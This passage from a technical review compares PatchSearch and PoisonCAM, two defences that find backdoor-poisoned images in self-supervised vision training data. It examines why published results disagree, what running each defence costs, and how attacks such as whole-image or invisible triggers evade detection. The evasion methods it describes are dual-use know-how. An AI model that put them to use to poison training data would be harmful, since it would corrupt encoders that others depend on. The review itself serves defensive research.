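Qian and colleagues call this procedure "cluster activation masking". The program hides pixels of the input image and leaves all of the encoder's activation channels untouched. "Activation" refers to the image's assignment to a cluster, which is the response that the program measures. Other defences instead switch off suspicious channels inside the encoder.

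PoisonCAM needs only the encoder's final embedding, whereas Grad-CAM needs the activations of a particular layer and the gradients of the score with respect to them. Masking also measures a region's effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients. In the poisoned images where Qian and colleagues found the Grad-CAM heatmaps too spread out, PoisonCAM's heatmaps were hottest on the trigger. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the difference is.

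Hiding pixels creates a problem that interpretability researchers call missingness bias. A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so a hidden region must be filled with something, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that the filling can bias the prediction. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) lists black pixels, noise and blurring as common fillings. It notes that the bias also distorts explanation methods such as LIME, which infer a feature's importance from how the prediction changes without it. In PoisonCAM, a blank square on the grass might move an image into a different cluster merely because the encoder has rarely seen blank squares.

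The majority cluster probably protects PoisonCAM from some of this. The program compares masked copies with each other, and all of them contain a blank square of the same size. If the square shifts every copy in the same direction, the majority cluster shifts too and no copy stands out. This doesn't help when the effect depends on the square's position.

With a vision transformer, the defender can mask a region more cleanly by dropping its tokens. Nothing has to be filled in, because each remaining token still carries its position. Both papers on missingness bias recommend this for transformers. Tokens are often 16 pixels wide, so dropping a four-by-four block would remove a 64-pixel square, close to PoisonCAM's default window. The defender could then place the square only at token borders, which would leave 121 possible positions, few enough to try them all.

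Masking may also change an image's cluster without covering a trigger. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe a defence for supervised classifiers that also hides regions and checks whether the prediction changes. They point out that hiding the part of the image the task depends on can change the prediction too. Their program therefore first excludes large regions likely to be the main object or the background. It also fills each hidden region with plausible content, from an image generator or the neighbouring pixels, instead of leaving it blank.

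PoisonCAM has no such filter, but it needs one less. Covering the face in a clean photograph of a Rottweiler may well change the image's cluster, making the face the candidate trigger. But PoisonCAM, like PatchSearch, then pastes the candidate onto other images, and most of those images should stay in their original clusters.

Masking is likely to have more trouble than Grad-CAM with several triggers in one picture. If an attacker pastes five copies of the square on a photograph and the program covers one, the other four can still keep the image in its cluster, so no single mask would stand out. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a similar limit, that hiding a weak trigger may change nothing when the image also contains a strong one. A Grad-CAM heatmap can highlight several copies at once, and PatchSearch worked well with five copies per image.

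### How the search differs from PatchSearch

After locating a candidate, PoisonCAM mostly follows PatchSearch, including the default settings of the greedy search and the poison classifier. It differs by using masking instead of Grad-CAM and by making two changes to how it counts.

One concerns the poison score. PoisonCAM counts every flip test image whose cluster changes, not only those that move into the cluster of the source image. In the same notation as before:

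$$\text{score}(x) = \#\{\, z \in X^f : c(z \oplus t) \neq c(z) \,\}$$

Suppose a poisoned image is in a cluster of mostly clean Rottweiler images, and its trigger sends 700 flip images to the main poisoned cluster and ten to the Rottweiler cluster. PatchSearch gives the poisoned image a score of 10, and PoisonCAM gives it at least 710.

The drawback of PoisonCAM's looser rule is that it also counts images that move only because the pasted square hides part of them. If a patch of grass moves 100 flip images to many different clusters, PoisonCAM gives it a score of 100, while PatchSearch may give it a score close to zero. PoisonCAM's count works as long as a real trigger moves far more images than an ordinary patch does, which is more likely when the backdoor is strong.

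PoisonCAM also changes how whole clusters are scored, which determines which clusters stay in the search. PatchSearch gives a cluster the highest score of any image in it, while PoisonCAM adds up the scores of the images it has drawn. If two images drawn from one cluster score 690 and 50, and two from another score 500 each, PatchSearch ranks the first cluster higher, while PoisonCAM ranks the second higher, by 1,000 to 740. The sum therefore favours clusters where high scores are common over those with a single unusually high score, such as one from a clean photograph with a very distinctive pattern.

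With only two draws per round, the choice of rule may matter little, because a single score of 700 will usually keep a cluster out of the bottom quarter under either one. Qian and colleagues present the search as following PatchSearch and don't discuss the difference. Their ablations vary the masks, the window and the clusters, but none compares Grad-CAM with masking under the same counting rule, so they can't show how much of PoisonCAM's performance comes from masking alone.

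Masking makes the search somewhat slower. For each image, Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass through the encoder, while masking takes 256 forward passes. Both methods then take another 1,000 passes per image for the flip test set. For 8,000 images, PoisonCAM takes about 10 million passes in total, about a quarter more than PatchSearch's 8 million.

### Choosing the masks

Qian and colleagues measured the quality of the candidates in two ways. The catch rate is the share of the real trigger that lies inside the candidate. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area shared by the candidate and the trigger divided by the total area they cover, so including background lowers it. A 60×60-pixel candidate that contains an entire 50×50-pixel trigger has a catch rate of 100% but an IoU of only 2,500 / 3,600, or 69%, which is the highest possible for a candidate of that size.

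They compared three ways of filling the window of a mask:

- Full covering hides every pixel in the window.
- Interval masking divides the window into small blocks and hides every other one, like the black squares of a chessboard.
- Random masking uses the same blocks and hides a random half of them.

Full covering had the highest catch rate and IoU. Its catch rate was close to 100% for every number of top candidates from 20 to 100. The poison classifier trained on these candidates also had the highest precision, with nearly 100% recall.

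This is what we would expect from the assumption behind the method. Half-filled windows leave half of the trigger visible even when placed directly over it. The triggers in the standard attack consist of a few large blurs of colour, so a chessboard of small holes would leave some of each colour visible. The encoder has also learned to recognise the trigger in crops that may cut part of it off, so it can probably still recognise the trigger with pieces missing.

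As the number of masks, B, increased, the catch rate, the IoU and the classifier's F1 score all rose and then levelled off, while the time per image kept growing. If the program processes the masks one after another, doubling B doubles the time for this step. Qian and colleagues chose 256 masks as a compromise.

The window size w sets both the size of the masks and the size of the candidate that PoisonCAM cuts out. Qian and colleagues varied it from 40 to 80 pixels. The IoU dropped sharply as the window grew, but much of this drop would occur even with perfect placement, because a larger candidate includes more background. A perfectly placed 80-pixel candidate has an IoU of only 39%.

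The catch rate, which is more informative here, rose at first as the window grew and then fell somewhat, as did the precision of the poison classifier. The early rise is expected, because a 40-pixel window can cover at most 64% of the area of a 50-pixel trigger. The later fall is more surprising, because a larger candidate should contain the trigger more easily. A likely reason is that large masks hide much of the dog along with the trigger, or enough of the dog alone to change the cluster, which blurs the map. Recall stayed fairly stable throughout, so a poorly chosen window mainly made the classifier delete more clean images.

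The PoisonCAM experiments used a 60-pixel window, as in PatchSearch. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size can't measure the catch rate and would need another way to choose the window size. PatchSearch's rule, which keeps the window size with the highest relative standard deviation of the poison scores, might also work for PoisonCAM because it too produces a score for each image. But PoisonCAM would need a new set of masks for each window size, whereas PatchSearch can reuse its heatmaps.

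Raising the number of clusters from 100 to 2,000 helped up to a point. This may be because poisoned images need to be in different clusters from clean images of the same category, and 100 clusters are probably too few for that when there are 100 classes. But the search also scores more images when there are more clusters (about 800 with 100 clusters and 16,000 with 2,000), which could also explain the improvement.

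All of these ablations used the easiest target category, Rottweilers, at a 0.5% poison rate. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, the attack without a defence succeeded 63.9% of the time on Rottweilers, the highest rate among ten targets, compared with 9.3% on pickup trucks. A weak trigger has less effect on how its images are clustered, so PoisonCAM may need more masks to locate it clearly.

Like Tejankar and colleagues, Qian and colleagues conclude that the search can begin before the encoder has converged, but their two test cases show that the timing varies considerably between targets. With laptops as the target, the trigger produced 2,390 false positives at epoch 60, close to the final 2,593. With geese, it produced 566 at epoch 60, about a third of the final 1,758.

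### Where the search goes wrong

Qian and colleagues sorted the remaining search errors into three types. In some images, a group of pixels happened to look like the trigger. In others, the trigger took up a large part of the picture, so a 60-pixel mask could hide only a fraction of the trigger. The third type was clean images with a pattern, such as a honeycomb, that itself acted as a trigger.

Better masks would not stop PoisonCAM from identifying the honeycomb as a trigger, because the honeycomb passes both of the method's tests. Covering it changes the image's cluster, and pasting it onto other images changes theirs. PatchSearch has the same problem with wind chimes.

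The poisoned images that the poison classifier missed tended to be unusually large or small. Pasting the patches at a wider range of sizes during training might help, since the classifier learns what a trigger looks like only from those pasted examples.

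## How accurate are the two methods, and why do their papers disagree?

Qian and colleagues tested PoisonCAM on nearly the same task that Tejankar and colleagues used for PatchSearch: a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3 on ImageNet-100, with ten target categories, a 50-pixel trigger and a 0.5% poison rate. They also ran PatchSearch using its published code, and got much worse results than the original paper reported.

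| | PatchSearch, original paper | PatchSearch, re-run by Qian and colleagues | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 1,567 | 12,808 | 1,571 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 5.4% | 49.3% |
| Recall | 98.8% | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Clean images deleted (calculated) | about 925 | about 12,260 | about 930 |
| Attack success, no defence | 34.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Attack success after cleaning and retraining | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
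| Accuracy on unaltered images after retraining | 70.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Patched accuracy after retraining | 64.5% | 58.5% | 63.2% |

All figures are averages over the ten targets. The row for clean images follows from the others, taking 650 poisoned images per dataset.

PoisonCAM's results are almost the same as those in the original PatchSearch paper. Each method deleted about 1,570 images, about 640 of them poisoned. Finding the trigger by masking is no more accurate on this task than finding it with Grad-CAM if the original figures are typical, but much more accurate if the re-run is. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on why the re-run went badly.

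### Most of the gap in attack success comes from three targets

Attack success after the re-run of PatchSearch was within 0.1 percentage points of attack success after PoisonCAM for all but three of the ten targets: laptops, pirate ships and ambulances. The table below shows those three and Rottweilers, with Tejankar and colleagues' false positive counts for each target converted to percentages.

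| Target | Original paper: no defence → PatchSearch | Re-run: no defence → PatchSearch | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 43.9% → 1.9% | 52.4% → 24.5% | 2.4% |
| Pirate ship | 18.5% → 0.03% | 22.2% → 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Ambulance | 15.1% → 0.3% | 9.6% → 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Rottweiler | 28.5% → 0.5% | 63.9% → 0.4% | 0.5% |

Recall in the re-run averaged 84.4%, but it probably split between targets in the same way. If it was about 99% for the seven targets where the backdoor disappeared, it must have averaged about 50% for the other three.

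Even where the re-run removed the backdoor, it deleted more images than necessary. On average, it removed about a tenth of the training set, and the retrained encoders were 66.9% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 69.3% for the undefended ones. For pickup trucks, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 65.6%. PoisonCAM did not reduce average accuracy.

### What "96% against 3%" measures

The PoisonCAM abstract reports 96% accuracy for trigger detection, compared with 3% for PatchSearch. These figures are the share of the 100 highest-ranked patches that showed the trigger, and they come from a single target category, Rottweilers. The poison classifier uses only the top 20 patches. Of these, 95% showed the trigger for PoisonCAM and 10%, or two patches, for PatchSearch.

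In the original experiments, all of the top 20 images were poisoned when the target was Rottweilers. Across all ten targets, 73.5% of the top 100 were poisoned. The two teams probably counted slightly different things, with Tejankar and colleagues counting poisoned images and Qian and colleagues counting patches that contained at least part of the trigger. A poisoned image from which the program had cut out a piece of grass would be a hit only by the first count. But a piece of grass rarely gets a high poison score, so this difference can't explain a drop from 100% to 10%.

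Rottweilers are also one of the targets for which the re-run removed the backdoor completely, so two real triggers among 20 patches were apparently enough. The poison classifier trains on up to 64,000 images, and if half of them carry a pasted patch, about 3,000 would show the real trigger. The classifier could learn to recognise the trigger from those images, while also learning to flag anything that resembled the other 18 patches. That would explain why the re-run could catch the poisoned images and still delete so many clean ones. It also means that the 3% is a poor guide to how well the retrained encoder resists the attack.

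### Possible causes of the poor re-run

Qian and colleagues ran PatchSearch and PoisonCAM on the same backdoored encoders, and PoisonCAM reuses PatchSearch's greedy search and poison classifier. Since PoisonCAM succeeded, the encoders must have contained a backdoor that a search could find, and the classifier must have worked when given good patches. PatchSearch's weaker results therefore probably come from how it locates and scores candidate triggers, the steps where the two methods differ.

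The papers may disagree because they used different encoders. Tejankar and colleagues had not released their trained models, so Qian and colleagues trained their own. PatchSearch works poorly on an encoder with a weak backdoor, but these backdoors were not weak. Attack success without a defence averaged 38.8%, compared with 34.5% in the original paper, and was more than twice as high for Rottweilers. However, attack success doesn't measure everything that affects the search, such as how many clusters the poisoned images occupy.

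This matters because PatchSearch counts only moves into the source image's cluster. Suppose the poisoned images fill five clusters and a trigger moves the flip test images evenly into them. PatchSearch would count only a fifth of the moves, while PoisonCAM would count them all. If the poisoned images were more spread out in the newly trained encoders, the stricter rule could have made PatchSearch less accurate even where Grad-CAM found the trigger.

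Qian and colleagues blame Grad-CAM, and the scattered heatmaps it produced for four targets are some evidence for this. A vision transformer has no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, so the program has to use another layer and arrange its tokens into a grid. In many transformers, the embedding comes from one extra token that gathers information from the others. After the last step in which tokens exchange information, the image tokens no longer affect that embedding, so their gradients are zero and the program has to use an earlier layer. An unsuitable layer could produce heatmaps like these. But Tejankar and colleagues found poisoned images using Grad-CAM on a ViT-B, so it can work on this architecture.

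Different settings seem a less likely explanation, because PoisonCAM uses PatchSearch's published defaults and Qian and colleagues don't describe a separate configuration for the re-run. A difference in the software or chosen layer could still have gone unnoticed. The program draws images at random, so chance affects individual searches, but it is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in deletions averaged over ten targets.

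Neither team has tested any of these explanations directly. Using the re-run's software on an encoder from the original study would show whether the encoders cause the disagreement. Running PatchSearch with masking in place of Grad-CAM, and then with the looser counting rule, would separate the effects of the two changes that PoisonCAM made. Each search takes only an hour or two, so these tests would be quick for anyone with access to both sets of encoders.

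### An outside run of PatchSearch

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, tested PatchSearch against their new attack. They publish a single image that shows a picture of the target category next to an unrelated photograph with the trigger in its centre. Random cropping often takes one view from each half, so training pulls the photograph with the trigger towards the target category. With about 650 such images in ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 84.8% of the time on MoCo v2 and 97.1% on SimSiam, another method that matches two views of an image. The standard attack succeeded about 51% of the time on both.

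PatchSearch did very badly here:

| | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 38,710 | 28,666 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Recall | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Attack success after cleaning and retraining | 61.0% | 77.1% |

In the MoCo v2 run, it caught 46% of the poisoned images by deleting about 30% of the dataset. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 30% of the poisoned ones, so this is not much better than chance. It did somewhat better in the SimSiam run, where it caught 49% of the poisoned images by deleting 23% of the data.

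This result shows that PatchSearch can fail badly on an encoder with a very strong backdoor, so a high attack success rate does not guarantee that the search will work. It does not settle the disagreement between the two papers, because the attack is different and the encoder seems to be too. Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 by default, and PatchSearch performs poorly with a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 even against the standard attack.

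Across these runs, precision was poor when PatchSearch deleted many images. It deleted between about 1,100 and 2,400 images in the original ImageNet-100 experiments, where nearly all of the top 20 patches came from poisoned images. It deleted about 6,000 when the data was clean, more than 10,000 on average in the re-run, and around 30,000 or more in the runs by Chen and colleagues. A defender can count the deletions without labels. If the poison classifier flags a tenth of the dataset, it has probably learned something much less specific than a single trigger, and the defender should check the patches before continuing.

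### Other poison rates and datasets

The two papers agree more closely at a 1.0% poison rate. The table also includes STL-10, a dataset with ten classes of 500 training images each. Qian and colleagues poisoned half of one STL-10 class, or 250 images, and averaged the results over three targets.

| Dataset and poison rate | Method | Images deleted | Precision | Recall | Attack success, before → after |
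|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PatchSearch, original | 2,368 | 59.5% | 99.0% | 51.2% → 1.5% |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PatchSearch, re-run | 10,741 | 20.9% | 99.0% | 50.4% → 2.0% |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PoisonCAM | 2,215 | 64.3% | 99.1% | 50.4% → 1.1% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PatchSearch, run by Qian and colleagues | 744 | 62.5% | 98.5% | 31.7% → 5.1% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PoisonCAM | 332 | 78.6% | 99.1% | 31.7% → 4.1% |

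The re-run now found as many of the poisoned images as the original, and for four of the ten targets it left a slightly lower attack success rate than PoisonCAM. But it still deleted about 9,500 clean images on average. With geese as the target, the backdoor was gone, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69.7% to 61.9%, a loss that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

Precision also rises with the poison rate, even if the detector is no better, because there are more poisoned images to find. PoisonCAM deleted about 930 clean images at both rates. The original PatchSearch deleted slightly more clean images at the higher rate, about 1,080 compared with 925, but its precision still rose from 48.3% to 59.5%. The number of clean images deleted is therefore a better measure of how selective a method is.

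On STL-10, both methods found nearly all of the poisoned images, but PatchSearch deleted about 500 clean images, roughly a tenth of the dataset, and PoisonCAM deleted about 85. An attack success rate of 4% or 5% is close to the lowest we could expect, because the undefended encoders assigned 3.3% of other images to the target by mistake even without a trigger.

Patched accuracy on STL-10 recovered less well. With cars as the target, PoisonCAM reduced attack success from 41.3% to 3.1%, but patched accuracy rose only from 41.2% to 43.6%. Few images with the trigger were now classified as cars, but most were still misclassified. Perhaps the pasted square hides too much of the picture. Qian and colleagues give no results for an encoder trained on clean data, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the backdoor.

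PatchSearch also worked well on smaller encoders in the original experiments. With a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL, it had 98.0% recall and 58.8% precision, and the encoder's false positives fell from 2,080 to 33, compared with 25 for a clean encoder. With MoCo v2, cleaning the data with a ViT-B reduced false positives from 703 to 37, compared with 35 for a clean encoder. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 61.9% to 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a clean encoder.

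PatchSearch uses no trusted data, and it compares well with the earlier defence that trains a student network on trusted images. At a 1.0% poison rate with MoCo v2, the model defended with PatchSearch had 49.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 50 false positives. The student network was about five points less accurate, even with a quarter of the dataset as trusted data, but had slightly fewer false positives.

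### A target outside the main dataset

An encoder's users may care about categories its developer never thought about. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes. They put the trigger on all 700 training images of one dish, added these to ImageNet-100, and trained a ResNet-18 with BYOL on the combined data. They then used the encoder to classify food.

The attack worked even better than usual. Averaged over chicken curry, steak, panna cotta and deviled eggs, the trigger produced 3,127 false positives among 5,000 images of other dishes, compared with 28 for a clean encoder. For deviled eggs, it produced 4,317. After PatchSearch cleaned the data, the average fell to 32. PatchSearch had a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 54.8%. The developer would not have needed to know that the encoder would be used to classify food.

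However, this may be an easy case for a method that relies on clustering. The 700 added photographs all showed the same dish and carried the trigger. Few other training images are likely to have looked like them, so k-means could easily have put them in clusters of their own. The test would be harder if the attacker hid the dish among thousands of clean food photographs.

### Several triggers at once

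Qian and colleagues also planted two or three backdoors in one dataset, each with its own trigger. The test with two backdoors used Rottweilers and tabby cats, and the test with three added ambulances. PoisonCAM's candidates covered more of the real triggers than PatchSearch's at every number of top candidates from 5 to 500. Coverage fell for both methods as the number of candidates grew.

Even if the top patches cover the triggers well, the defense can miss a backdoor when they all show the same trigger. The poison classifier learns from 20 patches by default, and the strongest backdoor tends to produce the highest poison scores. Since the attack is much weaker on ambulances than on Rottweilers, the top 20 could include many Rottweiler triggers and no ambulance triggers, leaving the classifier with no examples of the ambulance trigger to learn from. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the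 patches need to be diverse as well as accurate, and that the defender has to balance the two when choosing how many to use. For this experiment, they report only how well the candidates covered the triggers, so it remains unclear whether the retrained encoders would have been free of every backdoor.

### What it costs to clean a dataset

Training the encoder twice takes most of the time. For the ViT-B, the two trainings and the search take about 33.5 hours, slightly more than twice as long as training without a defence. PoisonCAM's slower search hardly changes the total.

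Stopping the first training early, as both teams suggest, would recover some of this time. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, stopping at epoch 100 of 200 would have saved about eight hours. At that point, the trigger produced 86% of its final number of false positives when the target was laptops, and 70% when it was geese. The backdoor was therefore already present, but neither team reports testing whether the search can find it in a half-trained encoder, and PatchSearch did poorly in the re-run despite a strong backdoor. A defender could save several checkpoints, search each one and look at the top patches. Even three extra searches would take less time than the eight hours saved.

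Both methods also discard clean images. At a 0.5% poison rate, the original PatchSearch and PoisonCAM each deleted about 0.7% of the clean images, which barely affected accuracy. The re-run of PatchSearch deleted nearly 10%. When the dataset contained no poison, PatchSearch deleted about 5% of it, and the retrained encoder was slightly worse on every measure. Patched accuracy fell from 64.6% to 63.2%, and false positives rose from 27 to 33. Developers who clean every dataset as a precaution would usually end up with a slightly worse encoder, since most of their datasets presumably contain no backdoor. Qian and colleagues don't report testing PoisonCAM on clean data.

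The same shares would mean much larger numbers for a collection like the billion Instagram images used to train SEER. The following is an extrapolation, because neither team has tested its method on anything nearly that large:

| Share of clean images deleted | Taken from | Clean images lost out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73% | PatchSearch, original, 0.5% poison rate | about 7 million |
| 4.7% | PatchSearch on clean data | about 47 million |
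| 9.7% | PatchSearch, re-run, 0.5% poison rate | about 97 million |

Losing 7 million images out of a billion would probably not affect overall accuracy much. It could still lower accuracy on particular subjects, because the classifier deletes images that contain certain patterns, such as honeycombs, and may remove much of one category.

Checking the deleted images by hand would be much harder in a much larger collection. In the original experiments, about two in five of the 1,567 deleted images were poisoned. In a billion images with a 0.1% poison rate, the same detector would delete about 8.3 million images, of which only 12% would be poisoned. If only 10,000 of the billion images were poisoned, about one in 740 deleted images would be poisoned, although nobody knows whether the attack would work with so few.

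The search might not scale well either. PatchSearch needs about 8 million passes through the encoder for 127,000 images, which equals 63 passes over the whole dataset. If the number of clusters had to grow in proportion to the dataset, the search would take about 63 passes over a dataset of any size. That is little computation compared with 200 epochs of training, but a lot for a developer whose training run goes through the data only once or twice.

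### How these tests compare with the rest of the field

The way researchers usually test backdoor defences helps explain disagreements like this one. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences from leading AI and security conferences. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images in ten classes, and about 20% used the full ImageNet. About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and most did not discuss how it affects a model without a backdoor.

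By these standards, the original PatchSearch paper is better than most. Tejankar and colleagues published their code, measured the running time, tested the method on clean data and used photographs of realistic size. But neither team tested detection on a dataset larger than ImageNet-100, and results from smaller datasets often don't carry over to larger ones. Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences against five attacks on three datasets. On the full ImageNet, every defence except Metasift either left the backdoor working or made the model useless.

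Their experiments also show how much a defence's results can vary between runs. They repeated one attack ten times on CIFAR-100, with the same network and 0.5% poison rate. The accuracy of most defended models stayed stable, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. Tejankar and colleagues averaged their results over five evaluation runs and ten targets. The repeated runs show how much the linear probe varies, but not how much the results would change if they retrained the encoder or repeated the search. Some of the difference between the two papers on any single target, such as laptops, could therefore be due to chance.

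Differences in tuning may also contribute to the disagreement. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they are. They recommend that researchers put the same effort into tuning each method they compare. Tejankar and colleagues developed PatchSearch on their own encoders, and Qian and colleagues developed PoisonCAM on theirs, so each method had an advantage on the encoders where it did well. The comparison would be fairer if an independent team ran both methods on newly trained encoders.

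The review also found that only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. Neither PatchSearch nor PoisonCAM was tested against one in its developers' experiments, which all used small square triggers.

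## What happens when the trigger is not a small patch or the poisoned images do not cluster?

PatchSearch and PoisonCAM need a trigger that fits inside a small square and poisoned images that fall into a few clusters. The standard attack meets both conditions, but other attacks violate one of them.

### Repeated squares and whole-image patterns

PatchSearch still worked when each photograph had five copies of the square. Accuracy on images with the trigger was 42.0% without a defence and 64.7% after PatchSearch, compared with 64.6% for a clean encoder. The extra copies helped the attacker only a little, raising the average number of false positives from 1,709 to 1,997.

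The trigger in that test was still a compact object that a program can cut out and paste elsewhere. Tejankar and colleagues warn that PatchSearch may be limited against future attacks because it assumes the trigger is a small patch.

Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, describe an attack called CTRL that breaks the assumption. Its trigger is a faint repeating pattern that covers the whole image and that people can't see. Because the pattern is everywhere, it survives random cropping and appears in both views of an image. They compared it with the small-square attack at a 1% poison rate, using BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR (another method that compares two views of an image with other images):

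| Dataset | SimCLR: square → whole-image | BYOL: square → whole-image | SimSiam: square → whole-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2% → 85.3% | 46.2% → 61.9% | 53.1% → 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2% → 68.8% | 6.3% → 42.3% | 4.9% → 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10.2% → 20.4% | 7.6% → 37.9% | 5.5% → 39.2% |

The figures are attack success rates. The comparison probably favors CTRL on ImageNet-100, because Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64×64 pixels. At full size and the same poison rate, Saha and colleagues had reached about 34% with the square on MoCo v2.

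Neither PatchSearch nor PoisonCAM looks well suited to a trigger that fills the whole image. A 60-pixel window covers 7% of a 224-pixel image. If PatchSearch cut such a window from an image poisoned by CTRL and pasted it on a picture of a lorry, the other 93% of the picture would lack the pattern. The encoder was trained on views filled by the pattern, so most lorry pictures would probably stay in their clusters. A much larger window would move them to other clusters whether or not it contained a trigger.

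PoisonCAM would have trouble with a trigger pattern that covers the whole image. Blanking out 7% of the image leaves nearly all of the pattern in place, so no mask should stand out. The poison classifier might also do poorly, because it trains on randomly resized patches, and resizing changes the spacing of a repeating pattern. These are inferences from how the methods work, not measurements. An encoder with a strong backdoor might respond even to a fragment of the pattern.

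### Invisible triggers and detectors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that several invisible or inconspicuous triggers designed for supervised classifiers worked poorly on self-supervised encoders. A trigger that slightly warps the image succeeded only 10.9% of the time on average, and two photo filters succeeded 25.9% and 21.5% of the time.

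Their explanation starts with a hypothetical, perfectly trained encoder that gives every altered view of an image the same embedding. If adding the trigger is one of the alterations used in training, the image has the same embedding with or without the trigger, so there is no backdoor. A real encoder also ignores changes that resemble those alterations, such as a slight colour shift.

The trigger that Zhang and colleagues designed avoids this problem. It succeeded 99.1% of the time on average over six pairs of training and downstream datasets, and its features are hard to tell from those of clean images. They tested it against Beatrix, a detector that looks for abnormal statistics in an encoder's features:

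| Training dataset | Visible patch: caught out of 500 | Invisible trigger: caught out of 500 | Clean images flagged out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 499 | 0 | 24 |
| STL-10 | 458 | 5 | 24 |

Beatrix flagged about 5% of the clean images but 1% or fewer of the images with the invisible trigger, so the trigger made an image look more normal than average.

This attacker is stronger than the one PatchSearch was designed for, because they train the backdoored encoder themselves and hand it over. The result shows that a trigger can escape detectors based on feature statistics, but not that someone who can only add poisoned images to a training set could do the same.

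### Do poisoned images stay apart from clean ones?

A backdoor works when the trigger moves images from other classes close to the target category. A detector that looks for a separate group works only if images with the trigger also stay some distance from clean images of the target category. The more thoroughly an encoder mixes the two, the less effective such a detector is.

Li and colleagues argue that self-supervised training mixes them by its nature. They measured this on CIFAR-10 with an entanglement ratio. They took 800 clean images from each class and made ten altered versions of each, for 80,000 reference images. They then put the trigger t on 1,000 other images and found the 100 nearest reference images to each in the embedding space:

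$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}\sum_{x}\frac{\#\{\text{neighbours of } f(x\oplus t) \text{ in the target category}\}}{100}$$

With ten classes, a trigger with no effect would give about 10% on average. As Li and colleagues made the trigger stronger, the ratio rose to 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate also rose and then fell, but at higher trigger strengths. In a supervised classifier, attack success rose to about 100% and stayed there however strong the trigger became. Such a classifier can learn to give two separate groups of images the same label, so the backdoor doesn't require the groups to overlap.

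They also give a theoretical reason. Assume that the embedding of an image with the trigger is a mixture, (1 − α) parts image and α parts trigger. For an image x′ from another class and a clean image x from the target category, the expected similarity then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x'\oplus t)\cdot f(x)\big] \;\ge\; \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 when α is 0.1, 0.4 when α is 0.5, and slightly below zero when α is 0.95. Li and colleagues read this as showing that entanglement first rises and then falls. Strictly, a lower bound that falls doesn't show that the similarity itself falls, so the evidence for the decline is the measurement.

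The entanglement ratio also doesn't show whether images with the trigger form their own cluster, which matters most for detection. All of the reference images are clean, so a ratio of 100% means only that the nearest clean images belong to the target category. Images with the trigger could be scattered among those clean images or form a tight clump just beside them, and the ratio would be the same.

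Activation Clustering, which needs each class to split into two groups, failed to single out the target class even when Li and colleagues supplied the true labels. They also tested SCAn, which looks for a class whose embeddings fit two groups better than one. With 0.5% of clean images flagged, SCAn caught 97% of images with a small patch in a supervised classifier. It caught 63% when the trigger was a whole-image pattern, and 28% when the same pattern was used in a self-supervised encoder. Changing the trigger and changing the type of training therefore each lowered detection by about 35 percentage points. The test also favored SCAn, because half of the 10,000 images it examined carried the trigger.

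This mixing should affect PatchSearch less than PoisonCAM, which needs the poisoned images to be in clusters with few clean ones. With CTRL, though, both methods would first have to extract the trigger, which seems to be the harder problem.

Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* that training a network to cluster images directly gives the trigger a second way to influence the groups. A developer might train such a network in the hope of getting cleaner groups than k-means produces from an encoder's embeddings. The network matches two views of each image, as an ordinary contrastive encoder does, but it also learns to assign both views to the same cluster, which reinforces any grouping based on the trigger. When several classes carry different triggers, the network may merge unrelated images into one cluster and split a single class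 among several. Their attack used high poison rates, from 5% to 20%.

### Backdoors too weak to find but strong enough to use

Every method that looks for a trigger's effect works less well when that effect is small. The backdoor in the ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 was too weak for PatchSearch to work well, yet the attack still succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary mistakes by a clean encoder. If an attacker can try ten different pictures, each with an independent 14.2% chance, at least one gets through 78% of the time. Searching with another encoder, as Tejankar and colleagues did, helps only if the defender can find one that learns the trigger well.

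A defender who tests candidate triggers cut from the training images can also underestimate a backdoor, because the attacker may later use a stronger version of the pattern than those images contain. In CTRL, strengthening the pattern only at test time raised attack success on CIFAR-10 from 36% to 99%.

Attack success may also understate the harm, because it counts only images that the trigger moves into the target category. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and used it to classify CIFAR-10. The trigger reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%, even though CIFAR-10 does not include the attacker's target category.

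### Forcing clean and poisoned images apart

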